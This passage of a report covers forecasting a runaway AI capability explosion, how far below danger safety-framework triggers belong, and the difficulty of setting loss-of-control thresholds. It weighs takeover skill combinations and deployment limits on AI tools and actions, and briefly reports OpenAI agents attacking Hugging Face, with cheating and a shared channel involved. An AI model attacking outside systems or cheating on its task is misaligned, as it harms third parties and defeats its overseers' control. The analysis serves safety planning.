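Even perfect data might not give enough warning of runaway AI progress. Li and colleagues also study a model in which improvements arrive at random times and each multiplies AI capability by the same factor. Improvements arrive at a constant average rate during steady growth, while in an explosion each one makes the next arrive sooner on average.

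They imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement the moment it happens. The observer knows the starting rate and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next in an explosion, and only has to decide which of the two processes is under way. For an error rate of at most 5% in either case, the number of improvements the observer needs to see is approximately

n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3),

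where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. The formula is accurate when ℓ is small. If ℓ is an eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many improvements. The number rises more slowly than ℓ falls because the acceleration accumulates, so later improvements are more informative than earlier ones.

To express this in months, Li and colleagues assume that capability initially doubles about every four and a half months, and they take their central values for feedback strength from an earlier paper.

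| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left | 5% to 95% range of months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

Progress in many small steps gives much more warning than progress in a few large ones. But a response that takes 12 months would, on average, be too late in every row of the table. If each improvement doubles capability, a 12-month response must start while the average doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Li and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, at which the chance of an explosion within a year is already 14%.

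As the date approaches, predictions of it don't become more precise relative to the time remaining. If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the remaining time is about 37% of its average, whether that average is 19 months or 19 days. Uncertainty about the feedback adds a long tail of later dates. With one illustrative range of values, and assuming an explosion comes, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 7% chance that it takes more than ten years.

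A real observer would usually know less than the ideal one. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that an observer who doesn't know the starting rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number is enough for every case, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks like steady growth. But real observers may have evidence that the model leaves out, such as records of how much research AI systems are doing. Li and colleagues stress that the dates are illustrations, not forecasts, and acknowledge that "one improvement" has no clear counterpart in real data.

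### Triggers in developers' safety frameworks

AI companies set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks without waiting for a precise forecast. Each threshold is a level of skill at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Companies choose these levels, and the outcome doesn't necessarily change sharply when a system reaches one. A threshold gives useful warning only if it is set far enough below the level of skill that would be dangerous.

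The necessary margin depends on how fast AI improves, how long safeguards take to prepare, how often the company tests its models and how inaccurate the tests are. If T is the longest time between tests and e is the largest measurement error, the trigger should be at least

v(R + T) + e

below the danger. Suppose safeguards take nine months, tests happen every three months and the error is one doubling of the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every three months, the margin has to be five doublings, so the trigger should be at about 3% of the dangerous horizon. If it doubles every seven months, 15% is low enough. A company that leaves its triggers unchanged while progress speeds up is therefore giving itself less warning.

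A model developer can move from one trigger to the next within months, as OpenAI's cyber levels show. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026, OpenAI treated a model launch as "High" in cyber capability for the first time. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the next level, and *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification on September 1, about seven months after the first High launch. If the safeguards for Critical had taken nine months to build, and work on them had started only when a model reached High, they would have been about two months late.

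OpenAI applied the High level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. A company that acts when it can't rule out a capability, instead of waiting for proof, in effect uses a lower threshold to allow for measurement error. The drawback is that some models get restrictions they don't need.

A serious incident could also happen below a threshold, even at a company that respects every one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI had classified any model as Critical. A capability threshold measures only the agents' hacking skill, but their access to a shared channel and their reasons for cheating also mattered.

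Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons raise a similar problem. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. A model can give significant help with weapons without giving enough to cross that threshold. This leaves open whether the safeguards required below CB-2 are strong enough for a model close to it.

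These thresholds mainly concern people who misuse AI. Thresholds for loss of control are even harder to set. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which capabilities an AI system would need to cause it, what smaller skills make up those capabilities, or how much of each would be dangerous. Companies had set thresholds for related abilities, but measured them in different ways. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. One of Google DeepMind's required that AI had already been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. A company can test for the first before it uses a model widely, but the second is met only after the speedup has happened.

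There is also no agreed method for combining measurements of separate capabilities. Suppose a takeover needs four independent skills to work on the same attempt, and a company sets a separate trigger at 80% reliability for each. A model with 75% reliability in all four sets off no trigger but has about a 32% chance of success. A model with 85% reliability in one skill and 5% in the others sets off a trigger but has only about a 0.01% chance. Multiplying the four scores would rank these models correctly, but the company would need to know which skills mattered and whether they failed independently.

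Because of these gaps, Stix and colleagues recommend limits that don't require knowing where the threshold is. These limits would restrict where companies and governments deploy AI systems, what tools and resources the systems can access, and what actions they can take. For example, a system that only needs to read a database would not be allowed to change it. Such limits make AI less useful, so Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to relax them as systems become more capable.
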